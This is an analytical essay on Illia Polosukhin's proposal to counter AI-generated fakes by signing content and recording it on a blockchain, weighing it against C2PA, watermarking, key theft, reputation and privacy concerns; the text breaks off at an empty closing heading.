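# Illia Polosukhin on signed content and blockchain records as a defence against AI fakes

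## What Polosukhin argued, and where

Illia Polosukhin, a Ukrainian-born computer scientist, worked on language research at Google and co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He then co-founded NEAR, a blockchain. In 2023 he argued in an op-ed and two interviews that the best answer to AI-generated fakes is to prove which content is genuine. Authors would sign what they publish, a blockchain would keep the record, and readers would judge each signer by reputation. He called this "sign-and-trace". The op-ed and both interviews are short, and none is a technical specification.

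Polosukhin came to blockchains by accident. In *User-Owned AI*, a September 2025 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalled leaving Google in 2017 to teach machines to write code. He needed to pay students in developing countries for training examples, but ordinary payment services could not reach some of them. He and his co-founder, Alex Skidanov, looked for a blockchain to handle the payments, found them all too slow and too hard to use, and built their own, which went live in October 2020. He therefore had both expertise in AI and an interest in promoting his own blockchain when he recommended blockchains as a defence against AI.

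### Hashes, signatures and blockchains

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits whether the file contains a sentence or a feature film, and changing a single letter or pixel gives a completely different result. With a good hash function, it is impractical to build a second file with the same fingerprint.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the author keeps secret and one that the author publishes. To sign an article *m*, the author's software computes the hash H(*m*) and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature *s*. A reader's software then takes the article, the signature and the public key, and returns yes or no. A yes means that someone holding the secret key signed exactly this text. *Privacy Preserving Reality Protection* (2024), a white paper on deepfakes from Princeton's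 DeCenter, describes the same use of signatures on a blockchain, where they verify who sent a message. Linking a key to a named person is a separate and harder task.

A blockchain is a shared ledger, kept by many computers, that people can add entries to but nobody can alter unnoticed. Polosukhin explained it to Cognitive Revolution in terms of how hard it would be to show a user a false record. He said faking one hour of Bitcoin's history would cost $2 million. NEAR relies on stake, meaning tokens that participants lock up and can lose if they cheat. As long as the holders of two-thirds of the stake follow the rules, he said, nobody can present a false history. This protects the record itself but does not guarantee that what the entries describe is true.

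### Proof of origin, detection and watermarks

*Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, defines deepfakes as AI-generated audio-visual content deliberately designed to misrepresent a person or thing. Polosukhin also worries about fake articles and quotations.

The obvious defence is detection, which means examining a file for signs that a machine made it. This needs nobody's cooperation, but detector builders have to keep up with generator builders. With watermarking, the developer of an AI model hides a signal in everything the model produces, and a matching program looks for it later. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, distinguishes watermarks from cryptographically signed provenance (a record of where content came from, who issued it and how it changed) and from fingerprinting, which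 relies on "soft" hashes.

Guo, a researcher who studies the robustness of watermarks, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that no watermark is perfectly robust, because an attacker can re-record the output, process the signal several times or feed it through another model. In the same article, Svilich said that a signature, by contrast, either verifies or doesn't, with "No false positives or guesswork". That is true only of whether a file matches its signature. A newspaper that crops a genuine photograph also breaks the match, and the software can't check a file that has no signature.

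The more important difference is who has to cooperate. Watermarking works only if the forger uses a model that leaves a mark, and a forger can pick one that doesn't. Signing relies only on honest publishers, who at least have a reason to do the work.

### The three statements of 2023

Polosukhin first made the case in *Illia Polosukhin* (2023), an interview that the crypto news site CoinDesk published on 27 March and Nasdaq reposted. CoinDesk interviewed him because he was appearing at its Consensus festival. He called AI "a tool to break" social systems, giving fake candidates for office and floods of lawsuits as examples. As a remedy, he proposed that the writer of an article sign it and the person interviewed co-sign it.

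A writer's signature shows that a particular journalist stands behind an interview, but it doesn't stop that journalist from making up quotes. Requiring the interviewee's co-signature is clever because a journalist who invented quotes would also need the interviewee's secret key to sign them.

The lawsuits are a different problem because they need not involve forgery. If a court receives ten thousand machine-written complaints, each one could carry the valid signature of a real plaintiff. Signatures might help a clerk count how many came from the same person, but they would not reduce the number of complaints. Impersonation and flooding both result from how easy it is to generate content, but signing mainly addresses impersonation.

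Polosukhin named the scheme in *Blockchain can save the media*, an op-ed for Blockworks. The article is undated, though its illustration dates from June 2023. It grants that political misinformation is old but argues that AI changes its scale and lets propagandists tailor it. Polosukhin asked readers to imagine "fake videos of entirely fake politicians", aimed at the beliefs of one audience or even one person. He wrote that this was "already possible" with ChatGPT and Bard, but in mid-2023 those systems wrote text and did not make video.

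He wanted "important media outlets" to adopt sign-and-trace. Software would attach a record of origin to an article, quote, image or video when it was created, and would add an entry each time someone interacted with it or referred to it. These later entries are the "trace", which a signature alone does not provide. He gave three reasons for putting the system on a blockchain: entries can link to a lasting digital identity, nobody can change them afterwards, and a community can set the rules for taking part. He also expected open records to let groups with different opinions share the work of auditing. He did not discuss C2PA, the main industry standard for signed provenance data, which needs no blockchain.

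His example of an invented politician is an awkward case for his own remedy. If a forger puts words in the mouth of a real senator, the missing signature reveals the forgery. But an invented politician has no original to compare with, and whoever invented him can generate a key pair and sign every speech with signatures that verify. The reader's only warning would be the politician's lack of a track record, so in this example the defence depends almost entirely on the reputation half of the scheme.

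Cointelegraph Magazine published the last of the three statements on 30 November 2023. Polosukhin's examples were phone calls in cloned voices and a different history textbook for every child. A phone call is live speech, with no published article to look up, so signing would have to happen inside the phone system. The textbook example suits a blockchain much better. A dishonest publisher could validly sign a thousand different editions, and each child's copy would pass the check. If the publisher had to enter every edition in a public ledger, anyone could see how many there were. Polosukhin did not spell this out, but it is one of the few cases where a public record would reveal something that a signature would not.

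### Who said it, and whether it is true

Polosukhin himself acknowledged that his scheme can establish who said something, but not whether it is true. A minister can sign a lie, and a state broadcaster can sign a deepfake its own staff made, with a signature that will verify for as long as the file exists.

He was less careful in the op-ed, where he wrote that outlets could "reliably source and validate real news stories" and that society needs "a handle on what is real online". Signatures establish a story's source, but readers still have to validate the story by deciding whether that source usually tells the truth.

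A related problem came up two years later in *A Positive Vision for the Future*, the second part of Polosukhin's conversation with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution. Polosukhin said a blockchain program could prove to a depositor that she will get her money back, because everything relevant happens on the chain, where the software can check it. For a cargo of steel that might sink with its ship, he fell back on probabilities and insurance. Labenz asked how the program could verify that the ship had sunk, and not merely that somebody had reported it. The same problem applies to nearly all news, because the events it reports happen off the chain.

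### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the case of 2023 runs like this:

1. AI makes fakes cheap, and lets a forger tailor them to one person.
2. Readers cannot tell these fakes from genuine content.
3. Regulation will not solve the problem for now.
4. Therefore genuine content must carry proof of its origin.

Much of Polosukhin's argument was prediction. He wrote that it "will soon become" incredibly difficult to know what is real, and he expected generated content to explode "in the very near future".

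He has been largely right about cost. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) describes research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, on videos in which two real legislators appear to call for surrender. The clips drew about 130,000 views on Telegram in two weeks, and according to the article, the barrier to making a convincing one is now much lower. But this was ordinary broadcast propaganda, with the same clips for everyone, so it doesn't support the forecast of a separate fake for each viewer.

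The claim about readers also looks sound, at least for faces. People recognise AI-generated faces poorly and often trust them more than real ones, according to *AI wygląda uczciwiej niż człowiek. Wspaniała wiadomość dla oszustów* (2026), a report on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. But the argument also requires that software can't reliably tell the difference, since otherwise better detectors would be enough. There is some support for this in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), which reported in October that OpenAI, itself a maker of such generators, had warned that US courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfake evidence. The technology has arrived roughly when Polosukhin expected, but the flood of fakes in court has not followed, as the same report adds that few cases have come to light so far.

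Polosukhin wrote that "old-school Big Tech regulation" was "neither practical nor possible at this point in time", but he gave no argument for this. His conclusion hardly depends on it, because a legislature could require publishers or camera makers to sign content, and regulation would then be the way to get signing adopted.

The weak point is the step from cheap fakes to signing what is genuine. A valid signature from a known outlet is useful from the first day, to any reader who checks it. Most readers, however, will meet fakes as files with no signature at all, and what they can infer from that depends on how many honest publishers sign. Let *f* be the share of fakes among all clips and *s* the share of genuine clips that carry a signature, and assume that no fake carries a valid one. The chance that an unsigned clip is fake is then

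*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)).

If one clip in ten is fake and publishers sign 5 per cent of genuine clips, an unsigned clip has a 10.5 per cent chance of being fake, barely above the 10 per cent for any clip. If they sign 95 per cent, the chance rises to 69 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 92 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is only for illustration, but at any modest share of fakes, a missing signature is weak evidence that a clip is fake until publishers sign nearly all genuine clips.

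Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who used to work at Palantir, accepts this condition. In *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’* (Smith, 2025), he argues that people will treat unsigned images as suspect once signing is normal, so attaching credentials has to become the default. Bores favours C2PA, and his model is HTTPS, the system of digital certificates that persuaded people to trust payments over the web. HTTPS is an encouraging precedent for signing, but it relies on certificate authorities, which Polosukhin objects to.

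The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, objects to the outcome Bores wants. It argues that if everyone expected credentials, platforms would flag anything without them as "untrusted", and whoever decided which signatures count could hold an oligopoly over journalistic media. As an example, it asks how a newspaper editor would know whether to trust a picture signed by an editing program that some creative kid wrote at home. I see no way to get the benefit without this drawback.

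 The missing signature becomes informative only when nearly everyone signs, and by then an honest person who hasn't signed looks like a forger.

### After 2023

Polosukhin's attention soon moved from forgers to the companies that run AI. In January 2024, *Self-Sovereignty Is NEAR* (Polosukhin, 2024) still described generative AI as a tool for manipulating people one at a time, but the manipulators were now the platforms. Netflix might generate a script to shape a viewer's opinion, and Facebook might reinforce it. His remedy was "user-owned AI", meaning AI that works for its user and that no single company controls. The only trace of his 2023 scheme was part of a sentence calling for "reputation systems to build more clarity around information and traceability". By May, *User-Owned AI is NEAR* (Polosukhin, 2024) used "provenance" to mean proof of how a model was trained and run.

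This was more a change of emphasis than of opinion. Polosukhin had already said in 2023 that he did not want AI to be "controlled and biased by a single company", according to a CoinDesk profile (2024).

In the second Cognitive Revolution conversation, from October 2025, Polosukhin returned to the lawsuit example but did not bring up signed media. He said AI could generate lawsuits and fax them to a court until the court could no longer function. Someone could likewise trade one dollar back and forth between two coins and report every trade in a million-page tax return. He said institutions keep working because few clever people try to break them and because trying takes effort. Blockchain engineers assume clever, well-funded attackers who never stop, and he wants governments to design for the same conditions. He mentioned Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which had come out the day before,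 but as a source of personal entertainment feeds.

He made the point about institutions again in Bankless' *AI, Surveillance, & the Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (2026), where he called the tactic "DDoSing the government", after the attack that knocks a website offline by flooding it with requests. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which he said now receives so many detailed filings that it runs AI over them before any expert reads them. He recommended that institutions use AI to handle what they receive, and that critical software be mathematically proven correct. The topics listed for The Smart Economy Podcast's *Illia Polosukhin of NEAR on AI Operating Systems & Blockchain Infrastructure* (2026), from the same month, include AI agents, formal verification and confidential inference, but not media authentication. He does not appear to have publicly argued for signing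 content since 2023.

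## How signing and recording content would work, and where it fails

Polosukhin never published a specification for sign-and-trace, so the procedure here is a reconstruction based on his op-ed and how NEAR accounts work. Suppose an invented newspaper, the Daily Courier, controls the NEAR account courier.near and wants to publish a photograph *m*.

1. The paper's software computes the hash *h* = H(*m*), which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256.
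2. It signs the hash with the paper's secret key *sk*, producing *s* = Sign(*sk*, *h*).
3. It sends the account name, *h* and *s* to the blockchain. The block that takes them in supplies the time.
4. A reader's software hashes the copy on her screen and looks for an entry with that hash. It then finds the public key *pk* that courier.near held at the time and runs Verify(*pk*, *h*, *s*).

If the check succeeds, whoever controlled courier.near signed exactly this file. If no entry turns up, the picture may be a forgery, an altered copy or a genuine photograph that nobody registered.

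The signature in step 2 is partly redundant. Every transaction on NEAR is already signed with an account's key, so the entry would identify the account without *s*. But a separate signature can accompany the photograph, and a reader who has the public key can check it offline.

*I Wasn't There*, the Princeton white paper on deepfakes by Shapiro, Alpturer and colleagues (2024), points out that a hash posted on a given day proves the file existed by then, though the file could be years older. It also notes that the hash reveals nothing about the content, so a newspaper could register a scoop before printing it.

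A busy picture desk would not want to pay for a separate blockchain entry for every photograph. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) describes the usual solution, a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. With 1,024 pictures, the software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. After ten rounds, one 32-byte hash remains, called the root, and only that goes on the chain. Each picture carries the ten hashes that a reader's software needs to recompute the root, a total of 320 bytes. The number of hashes per picture grows very slowly, so about a million pictures (2²⁰) would need twenty each, or 640 bytes.

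The 320-byte proof is tiny next to a photograph of several megabytes. The main drawback of batching is that the chain no longer contains the picture's own hash. If a website strips out the proof, the reader can't find the picture by searching the chain, so somebody has to run an index. Batching also hides how many editions the dishonest textbook publisher in the example has recorded, because a root looks the same whether it covers two or a thousand.

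The same tree could help with quotations, which Polosukhin wanted to cover. In a forum discussion, *Countering AI disinformation and deep fakes with digital signatures*, one commenter objected that quoting from a signed article would break the signature. That is true if the publisher hashes the article as a whole. If it hashes each of sixteen paragraphs separately and combines the hashes in a tree, a reader who sees only one paragraph can check it with four hashes, or 128 bytes, but can't tell whether the next paragraph retracts it.

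### Whose key is it?

Like the invented politician, a forger calling himself the Daily Courier could pass the check in step 4 with his own key, so the check is reliable only if the reader has the right public key. Polosukhin examines how readers would get that key more closely than most advocates of signing do, and he rejects the two obvious answers.

A newspaper could post its key on its website, but anyone who breaks into the site can replace the key along with the pictures, and a reader who visits afterwards has nothing to compare it with. Alternatively, a certificate authority could vouch for the key. As an example of what can go wrong, Polosukhin cites Symantec, a security company that ran several large certificate authorities and, by his account, was hacked.

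In Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) wrote that Symantec had admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, including Google. Google found several more within minutes. Symantec then did another audit and found a further 164, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) adds that Symantec had let outside organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security deficiencies there. Neither account describes a hack. Symantec disputed the scale, saying publicly that one batch contained 127 bad certificates, not the 30,000 Google alleged, TechTarget reported. Google removed Chrome's trust in Symantec's old certificates anyway, in stages.

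The corrected example supports Polosukhin's argument at least as well as his own version. An authority whose whole job was to vouch for others did that job wrongly and couldn't work out how often, whereas a break-in can happen to any organisation. However, a public log that didn't use a blockchain exposed the problem.

That log was part of Certificate Transparency, a system of public records where anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued. Operators can add entries, and outside software can check that they haven't removed any. Authorities can still issue a bad certificate, but the domain's owner has a chance to spot it. After the 2015 affair, Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, and said Chrome might otherwise show users a warning.

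C2PA checks signers against a trust list. The signing software attaches a manifest to the file, containing statements about how the picture was made and edited, a hash of the picture and a signature. According to Microsoft, the signer's key comes with an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use. Young and colleagues write in their January 2026 Microsoft report that a checking program looks for a manifest, confirms that the signer's certificate is valid and on a trust list, and compares the hash in the manifest with the hash of the file. Since 2025 a conformance programme has certified the products and certificate authorities that belong on the official list. This gives the reader a usable answer, but it also gives the coalition behind C2PA the gatekeeping power that worries the ACLU.

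An on-chain registry ties a key to an account name and shows every reader the same key, but it doesn't tie the account name to a newspaper. Anybody could open an account called daily-courier.near, so a new reader would need someone outside the chain to tell her which account is real. The paper would probably do that on its website, where a hacker could briefly advertise a false account. This is a milder form of the website problem, because the hacker couldn't give the false account the real one's years of entries.

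The main advantage of a blockchain over Certificate Transparency is that users don't have to rely on particular log operators. People who distrust one another can agree on a single order of events that includes both key changes and the publication of photographs. That could matter to an exiled newspaper that no government or industry coalition wants to vouch for. Young and colleagues suggest research into something similar, a decentralised store of manifests from which a photographer could recover the original, dated manifest after somebody else re-signed the picture as AI-generated.

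The gain is smaller than it sounds for most readers, because they would look up the entry through a company's app and have to trust that app unless their software checks the chain's own proofs. A blockchain also has nobody who can cut off a bad authority for most of the web at once, as Google could in 2017. Polosukhin would call that an advantage, and for the exiled newspaper it is. But readers facing many bad certificates would have to wait for each app to decide whether to cut off the authority that issued them.

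### Stolen keys and broken algorithms

A NEAR account has a readable name, and its owner can replace the keys that control it, as Astafiev explains in *Preparing NEAR for the Quantum Computing Era*. Astafiev is chief technology officer of Near One, which develops the protocol. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the address comes from the key, so a new key means a new address. NEAR's design suits publishers because readers could know the Daily Courier as courier.near for decades, even as it replaced its keys.

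Suppose a thief copies a newspaper's signing key on 10 March, and the newspaper notices on 14 March and deletes the key. Photographs recorded before the 10th can still be trusted, because the chain shows when they were recorded. The thief can't add entries after the 14th. Entries from the four days in between are doubtful, and the newspaper will have to check them by hand. Without a dated record, the theft would do far more damage, because the thief could sign a fake next year and claim that it dated from February. An ordinary timestamping service offers the same protection, and Starling Lab notes that such services have existed since 1991.

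For this to work, reader software must check each photograph against the key the account held when the entry was recorded. Otherwise, every old photograph will fail the check after a routine key change. The newspaper must also notice a stolen key before the thief uses it to lock the newspaper out, which is possible because a full-access key can add and delete other keys.

A key can also fail if someone breaks the mathematics behind it. NEAR accounts use a signature scheme called Ed25519 by default, and a large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the public one. NEAR Protocol (2026) announced in July that accounts could now use ML-DSA, a scheme designed to resist such computers and approved by NIST, the US standards agency.

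The new signatures and their keys are much larger than Ed25519's. A public key takes 1,952 bytes instead of 32, and a signature takes 3,309 instead of 64, according to FastNear's developer guide *Post-quantum keys*. NEAR stores only a hash of the key on the chain. Batching removes most of the remaining overhead, since one signature on the root of a hash tree of 1,024 pictures comes to about three bytes per picture.

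The protection is still incomplete. An existing key of the old type has to approve the new one, so an attacker who has already broken the old key can add his own. An owner who adds an ML-DSA key but keeps the old one is no safer than before. The validators, the computers that maintain the ledger, also still use Ed25519. If Ed25519 were broken, an attacker could impersonate them even if the newspaper's own key were secure.

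*Post-Quantum Readiness in EdDSA Chains* (Baldimtsi, Chalkias and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for owners to reclaim their accounts. Ed25519 software derives the secret key by hashing a random seed, so an attacker who calculates the key still doesn't have the seed. The owner can prove that she knows the seed without revealing it, and use that proof to authorise a new key. In the prototype, the proof takes 6.2 seconds to make and 2.3 seconds to check, and is 5.4 megabytes in size, which is acceptable for a one-time recovery.

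This became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it doesn't show whether Ed25519 or any other particular signature scheme is affected. But it rules out an effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA, and NIST (2026) remains confident in them.

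The cryptographer Valsorda (2026) goes further in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He concludes from the US National Security Agency's advice of 2 December that 256-bit elliptic curves, including Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The agency told operators to look for EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, and did not single out RSA, an older alternative. But its list consists of algorithms that its guidelines had never approved, so EdDSA could be on it without any new attack. Neither company has confirmed his reading. A publisher on NEAR has good reason to switch to ML-DSA now, whether or not he is right.

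### False content with a valid signature

Even with sound keys, a signature doesn't show that a human made the content. A columnist can sign text pasted from a chatbot, and the signature will still verify. Cameras seem to avoid this problem because they can sign an image at the moment of capture, before anyone has had a chance to alter it.

Signing can fail even when nobody breaks the cryptography. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that in September 2025 a user got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an image the camera hadn't taken. Nikon had released the signing function on 27 August and confirmed the fault on 4 September. It then suspended the service and revoked every signature issued so far, including those of honest photographers, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). heise online's *Photo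 news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images after that.

A blockchain would not have prevented any of this, because the false picture would have been recorded on it with a valid signature. It could have listed revocations in one place, but the checking sites would still have had to consult that list.

Even if a camera has no faults, someone can point it at a good monitor showing an AI-generated scene, and the signature will be correct because the sensor did record that light. Young and colleagues describe a variant in which an attacker takes a screen capture of a synthetic image and signs it as camera-made with a stolen certificate. A checking program can catch this variant if someone has reported the theft, but that check doesn't catch a photograph of a monitor, which requires no stolen certificate.

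They are also sceptical about signing on personal computers. The owner of a PC can usually replace any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Security chips can stop an attacker from copying the signing key, but they do little to stop the wrong program from using it. Phones are better protected, and signing in a company's data centre is safest. This is awkward for Polosukhin, who wants individuals to be able to sign without depending on a large company. C2PA's newer certificates record how secure the signing device was, but this helps only if the programs that check signatures show that information in a form readers understand.

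Accurate provenance can also mislead. In another of their scenarios, an attacker takes a genuine photograph, changes a minor detail with an AI tool and lets the tool sign the result. The manifest correctly records an AI edit, but a crude checking program then labels the whole picture as AI-modified, which discredits a real photograph. Showing the original and marking the edited area would defeat this trick.

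Dates have a similar weakness. Starling Lab argues that when two versions conflict, the earlier one is probably the original. Its example is the 1980 film *The Shining*, starring Jack Nicholson, and a 2019 deepfake that put Jim Carrey in his role. This works if the original is already on record. But a photographer in a war zone may be offline for a day, and anyone who gets her picture in the meantime can alter it, register the altered version before she registers hers, and accuse her of forgery. Dates also don't help expose a fake of an event that never happened, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

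### Genuine content that fails the check

The most common failure will probably come from routine changes to the file. Once a messaging app recompresses the Courier's photograph, or a blogger crops it, it looks the same as a picture that nobody signed.

One fix is a signed history of edits, which C2PA supports. When a picture editor crops a photograph, they sign the new version and attach the earlier signature, so that a reader can trace the picture back to the camera. This works inside a newsroom, where everyone has the right software and a reason to use it, but bloggers and messaging apps have to cooperate too. Readers also have to trust each editor, because software can record that someone removed an object from a picture but can't tell whether the object mattered.

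When a file has lost its manifest, a watermark that carries an identification number can help, because a checking program can use the number to fetch the manifest from a database. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either a valid manifest was attached or a watermark led to a stored one, and the manifest's hash matched the file exactly. A watermark can therefore support high confidence in a picture that has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged. If a messaging app has recompressed the picture, the watermark may well survive, but the hash won't match. Young and colleagues would generally keep such a result from the public, because they fear people would trust it too much.

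Perceptual fingerprints, or soft hashes, tolerate these changes. They summarise roughly how a picture looks, so a smaller or recompressed copy usually has the same fingerprint. The same tolerance means that a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint, and that two different pictures can share one. Young and colleagues consider soft hashes useful for investigators who can compare the candidates by eye, but not enough for high confidence. They would be even weaker on a public blockchain, because every reader's software would need to compute the fingerprint, and a forger could run the same program and keep adjusting a fake until it matched.

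## Identity, reputation and the link to user-owned AI

Polosukhin wanted readers to judge each signer by reputation, but he didn't explain in his Blockworks op-ed how anyone would use a signer's record to make that judgement.

In March 2026, Polosukhin told Bankless that AI agents would need something like a credit score. Credit scores work because a missed payment is easy to verify and lenders have good reason to report it. False news stories are harder to count because somebody has to decide that a story was false. A ledger can show what a newspaper published and that it later issued a correction, but if software only counted corrections, a newspaper that admitted its mistakes would score worse than one that never did.

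Reputation also deters lying only while it is worth more than the liar would gain. If the Courier would lose $2 million in future profit once readers stopped trusting it, its owner has no financial reason to publish a fake that earns $50,000. But someone who needs voters to believe a fake video on the eve of an election might pay $3 million for the newspaper and publish the video, even though this would destroy the paper's reputation.

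### Vouching for a reporter

Few readers know individual reporters, so a newspaper would have to vouch for them with its own reputation. A paper such as the Courier could sign a statement that the account analim.near has belonged to one of its reporters since 1 March, and record it on the chain. When she leaves, the paper records her departure there too. Readers' software can then check whether the statement was in force on the day she published. The public, dated record also protects her, because the paper couldn't backdate her dismissal to disown a story it regretted.

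*Verifying Humanness* (2025), a conference talk on digital identity, notes that anyone who can cryptographically sign data can issue a credential. A fake newspaper can therefore vouch for fake reporters, so readers have to be able to trace a credential back to an account they already trust.

That suits staff reporters at known newspapers but does little for a passer-by who films a police shooting. Her video and a forger's would both carry a valid signature from an account with no history.

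### Buying an old account, or a thousand new ones

Fake accounts are cheap on ordinary platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Smaller vendors also resell existing accounts or build up new ones by hand.

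An established NEAR account would be easy to sell. Because owners can replace their keys, the seller only has to add the buyer's key and delete their own, and the account keeps its name and years of entries. The ledger records the change of key, but careful publishers change keys too. Reader software could flag every account with a recent key change as untrustworthy, but that would penalize publishers for good security.

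New accounts matter most in votes, which Polosukhin's mix of communities might use to audit content. If 1,000 honest people vote on whether a story is genuine, 1,001 fake accounts can outvote them. Creating those accounts would cost about $260 at the American price for text-message checks. NEAR's governance avoids this by weighting votes by stake. Polosukhin told Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that this was the least bad option for now, because giving each person one vote, or rewarding contributions, was too hard.

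Voting by stake makes some sense for decisions about the blockchain itself, since token holders lose money if they choose badly. But a wrong verdict on a news story would barely move the token's price, so a rich voter could back a lie at little cost.

Princeton DeCenter (2024) outlines a system in which claimants submit evidence, validators judge it, and economic incentives discourage false claims. Deciding whom to reward is difficult, because validators who earn money for agreeing with the majority have reason to guess how others will vote, regardless of the evidence. With Polosukhin's mixture of communities, readers would still have to choose whom to trust when communities disagree, but the approach could be useful when opponents agree. If both supporters and critics of a government accept a video, that is better evidence than either group's approval alone.

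### Would proof of personhood help?

A proof-of-personhood credential shows that an account belongs to a unique person, ideally without revealing which one. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta describes systems that rely on body scans, government documents, or other people who vouch for the user. She also co-wrote a 2024 proposal under which each issuer would give a person only one credential, and that person would appear under a different pseudonym on each website.

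This would make it much harder to swamp an audit with fake voters. It could also stop a signer caught lying from starting again under a new name. But if readers accept credentials from ten issuers, one person can have ten credentials. And because people have a different pseudonym on each website, a reputation earned on one doesn't carry over to the next unless they choose to link the pseudonyms. DiResta also expects people to rent out verified accounts, as "mules" already do in banking.

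NEAR had its own version at about the time of the op-ed. On 16 June 2023, NEAR Foundation's *NEAR Digital Collective’s I-AM-HUMAN Welcomes Its First 1000 Verified Humans* (2023) announced the project's first milestone. Users scanned their faces and received a "soul bound" token, which they couldn't transfer to another account. But a user can sell a NEAR account by changing its keys, so a buyer could get the token along with the account.

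I-AM-HUMAN itself kept no face scans, according to its *Data Use and GDPR*. Its partner Fractal stored a hash of each user's 3D face profile off the blockchain and would delete it on request. In July 2024 a breach at Fractal, whose clients included NEAR, exposed names, addresses and images of identity documents. CryptoSlate's *Web3 KYC vendor Fractal ID loses over 50k users’ passport info* put the number of victims above 50,000, but also gave the share as 0.5 per cent of a million users, which is 5,000. The article doesn't establish whether the breach affected anyone in I-AM-HUMAN.

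Other systems have had worse problems. DiResta reports that in leaked audio from 2025, Humanity Protocol's founder admitted the company had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs". In India, failures of the biometric identity system have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations. In a survey that DiResta helped run, more than 75 per cent of respondents said they would use such credentials for financial or medical services, but only about 25 per cent said they would use them for social media.

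Personhood credentials have limited benefit for news, because a reader deciding whether to believe the Courier already knows that humans run it. They would do more for public consultations and product reviews, where the problem is one person posing as thousands.

### Recording every use

If people used signed items a billion times a day, recording each use on a blockchain would take about 11,600 transactions a second. In May 2024 Polosukhin put NEAR's traffic at "millions of transactions per day". If that meant five million, or about 58 a second, sign-and-trace would need 200 times as many transactions as NEAR was handling.

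He would probably answer with sharding, which divides the ledger among groups of computers so that adding computers adds capacity. NEAR has since launched dynamic resharding, a topic of The Block's *The Privacy Renaissance ft. NEAR’s Illia Polosukhin* (2026). At 200 bytes per entry, a billion uses a day would also add 73 terabytes of data a year, before any backup copies. Combining 1,024 entries under one hash would cut the load to about 11 transactions a second, but the public could no longer see the individual uses unless someone published the full list.

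Every transaction would also carry a fee, and Polosukhin, who signed both 2024 essays as chief executive of the NEAR Foundation, stands to gain from the traffic. This doesn't make the parts of his scheme that need a blockchain wrong, but it is a reason to examine them closely.

The trace depends on cooperation, which is a bigger problem than capacity. A propagandist who copies the Courier's photograph and changes the caption won't record it. The public record would cover people who follow the rules and miss much of the misuse it was supposed to reveal. A long list of uses wouldn't show that an item was trustworthy either, because anyone could fake them. An earlier study cited by the University of Cambridge found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views of a typical social media post.

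The trace would also expose readers. Suppose a woman in an authoritarian state shares a banned article from a pseudonymous account, and a year later uses the same account to pay for something through an exchange that knows her name. Anyone who links the account to her name can look up everything she has shared from it, and she can't delete any of it.

This conflicts with Polosukhin's later demands. In his January 2024 essay on self-sovereignty, he wrote that people need to own their data and consent to how others use it. He warned that thieves will steal data held in one hackable place, and that governments will use whatever data they can get to maintain or increase their power. Both could see a public record of reading habits without breaking in. By August 2026 he was arguing for confidential transactions, according to The Block. He could remove much of the conflict by recording only publishers'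 reuse. A newspaper that licenses an agency photograph could sign its own version and link it to the agency's entry, without any record of its readers.

### Provenance without a name

Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights network WITNESS, supports provenance and led work on threats and harms within the coalition behind C2PA. But he told the Carnegie Council in early 2024 that such a system could become "a proxy for identity". Many countries have passed "fake news" laws, which often make people prove that they are journalists or supply more information about themselves. A government could use a system designed to authenticate videos to find out who filmed them. Gregory wants audiences to see how someone made a piece of media, without the system demanding too much information about that person.

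He also points out that people who investigate influence campaigns usually follow actors, because it is hard to tell from a single item whether anyone meant to deceive. This supports Polosukhin, since reputation also attaches to the signer rather than to a single item. Reputation requires a lasting identity, which need not be a legal name.

An activist could sign her videos under one pseudonym for years and earn trust. But if the police seized her phone and found the key, they could link her to all of them. Selective disclosure lets her reveal one fact from a credential, such as her press association membership, and withhold the rest.

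A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting her prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The Courier, for example, could record a single hash covering the public keys of its 200 journalists. A reporter could then prove that she holds the secret key matching one of them without showing which. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) includes institutional affiliation among the facts a person could prove privately. Readers couldn't tell which of the 200 journalists wrote the piece, but the reporter would earn no reputation of her own, and readers would have to rely on the Courier's.

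These methods answer Gregory's technical objection better than his political one. A government can still require apps to reject any signature without a legal name, and a court can order the newspaper to say who wrote the story.

### From publishers to models

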